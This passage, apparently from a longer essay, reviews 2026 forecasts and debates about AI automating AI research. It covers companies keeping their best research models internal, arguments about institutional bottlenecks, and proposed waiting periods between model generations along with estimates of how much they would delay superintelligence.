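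The study is more useful for the reasons people gave. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half thought companies would keep them internal and a fifth thought companies would release them. Twelve participants pointed out that releasing such a model would help competitors, and ten mentioned that serving customers uses compute that could go to research. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

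### Fast laboratories and slow institutions

If companies do keep their best research systems to themselves, progress inside them could speed up while most of the world sees little change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the opposite view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), arguing that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), calling such technologies "normal" even though they transformed society.

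Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply that clinical trials take years, so faster drug discovery would not help much. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think this reply overlooks that people could also change how they test drugs. A slow institution can get faster, but someone has to reform it, and a more capable model does not do that by itself.

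This is a strong argument about when AI would change everyday life but a much weaker one about the date of an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use a new system in its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or regulators. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who are not very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

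Cotra illustrates the disagreement by imagining that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Someone who answers two and someone who answers 50 could predict the same date for AGI but expect very different decades after it.

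Laboratories still need money from the wider economy. Ten of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected financial pressure to push companies towards releasing their models, and a startup founder among them said the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. If customers adopt AI slowly, revenue may grow too slowly to pay for the chips that the next round of research needs. Slow adoption could therefore delay a ratchet that depends on more compute, but have less effect on one driven by software alone.

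Kapoor and colleagues' second argument also applies inside the laboratories. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use checkable tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If AI remains that much worse at choosing good research questions than at writing code, even a company that used AI everywhere would still need people at the centre of its research, and the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive after 2027.

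That result applies to the agents Kapoor and colleagues tested, and METR's researchers have found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test regularly with better systems. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so evidence could settle part of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project within a year or two.

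### Slowing the loop on purpose

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 and Christiano's one-in-three estimate assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Pressure to slow down grew in 2026. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that in September, AI researchers and company leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, called for ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research if necessary. They warned that a year's worth of advances could happen in weeks.

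That month *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argued that AI companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

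Under the proposed speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. In Ord's terms, this would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out a finite-time singularity for as long as the rule held. But a 60-day wait would still allow about six generations a year.

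Research would continue during the wait, because the company could keep using the best model that had already finished its wait. Suppose again that ten years of work remain and that each year's models double the pace of research. With 60-day-old models, research would run at about 89% of the pace possible with the newest ones, so the work would take roughly seven or eight weeks longer. This estimate doesn't include the delay that slower research would cause to every later improvement.

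Two analyses include that effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much the wait would delay the AI Futures Project's two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
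|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement doesn't confirm the model. Lifland also makes the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to trigger it.

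Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, on Gould and Bostock's figures. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, which it describes as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice, but he wants a longer one and limits on the compute that companies can use for AI research.

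The effect of a delay also depends on where in the process it falls. Lifland estimates that putting off one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He says the model probably underestimates the effect slightly, but a company that kept improving its methods in the meantime would lose very little.

A delay of several years would take more than restraint by one company. Lifland thinks it would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, since a rival that stole them could continue from the same point while the original developer waited.
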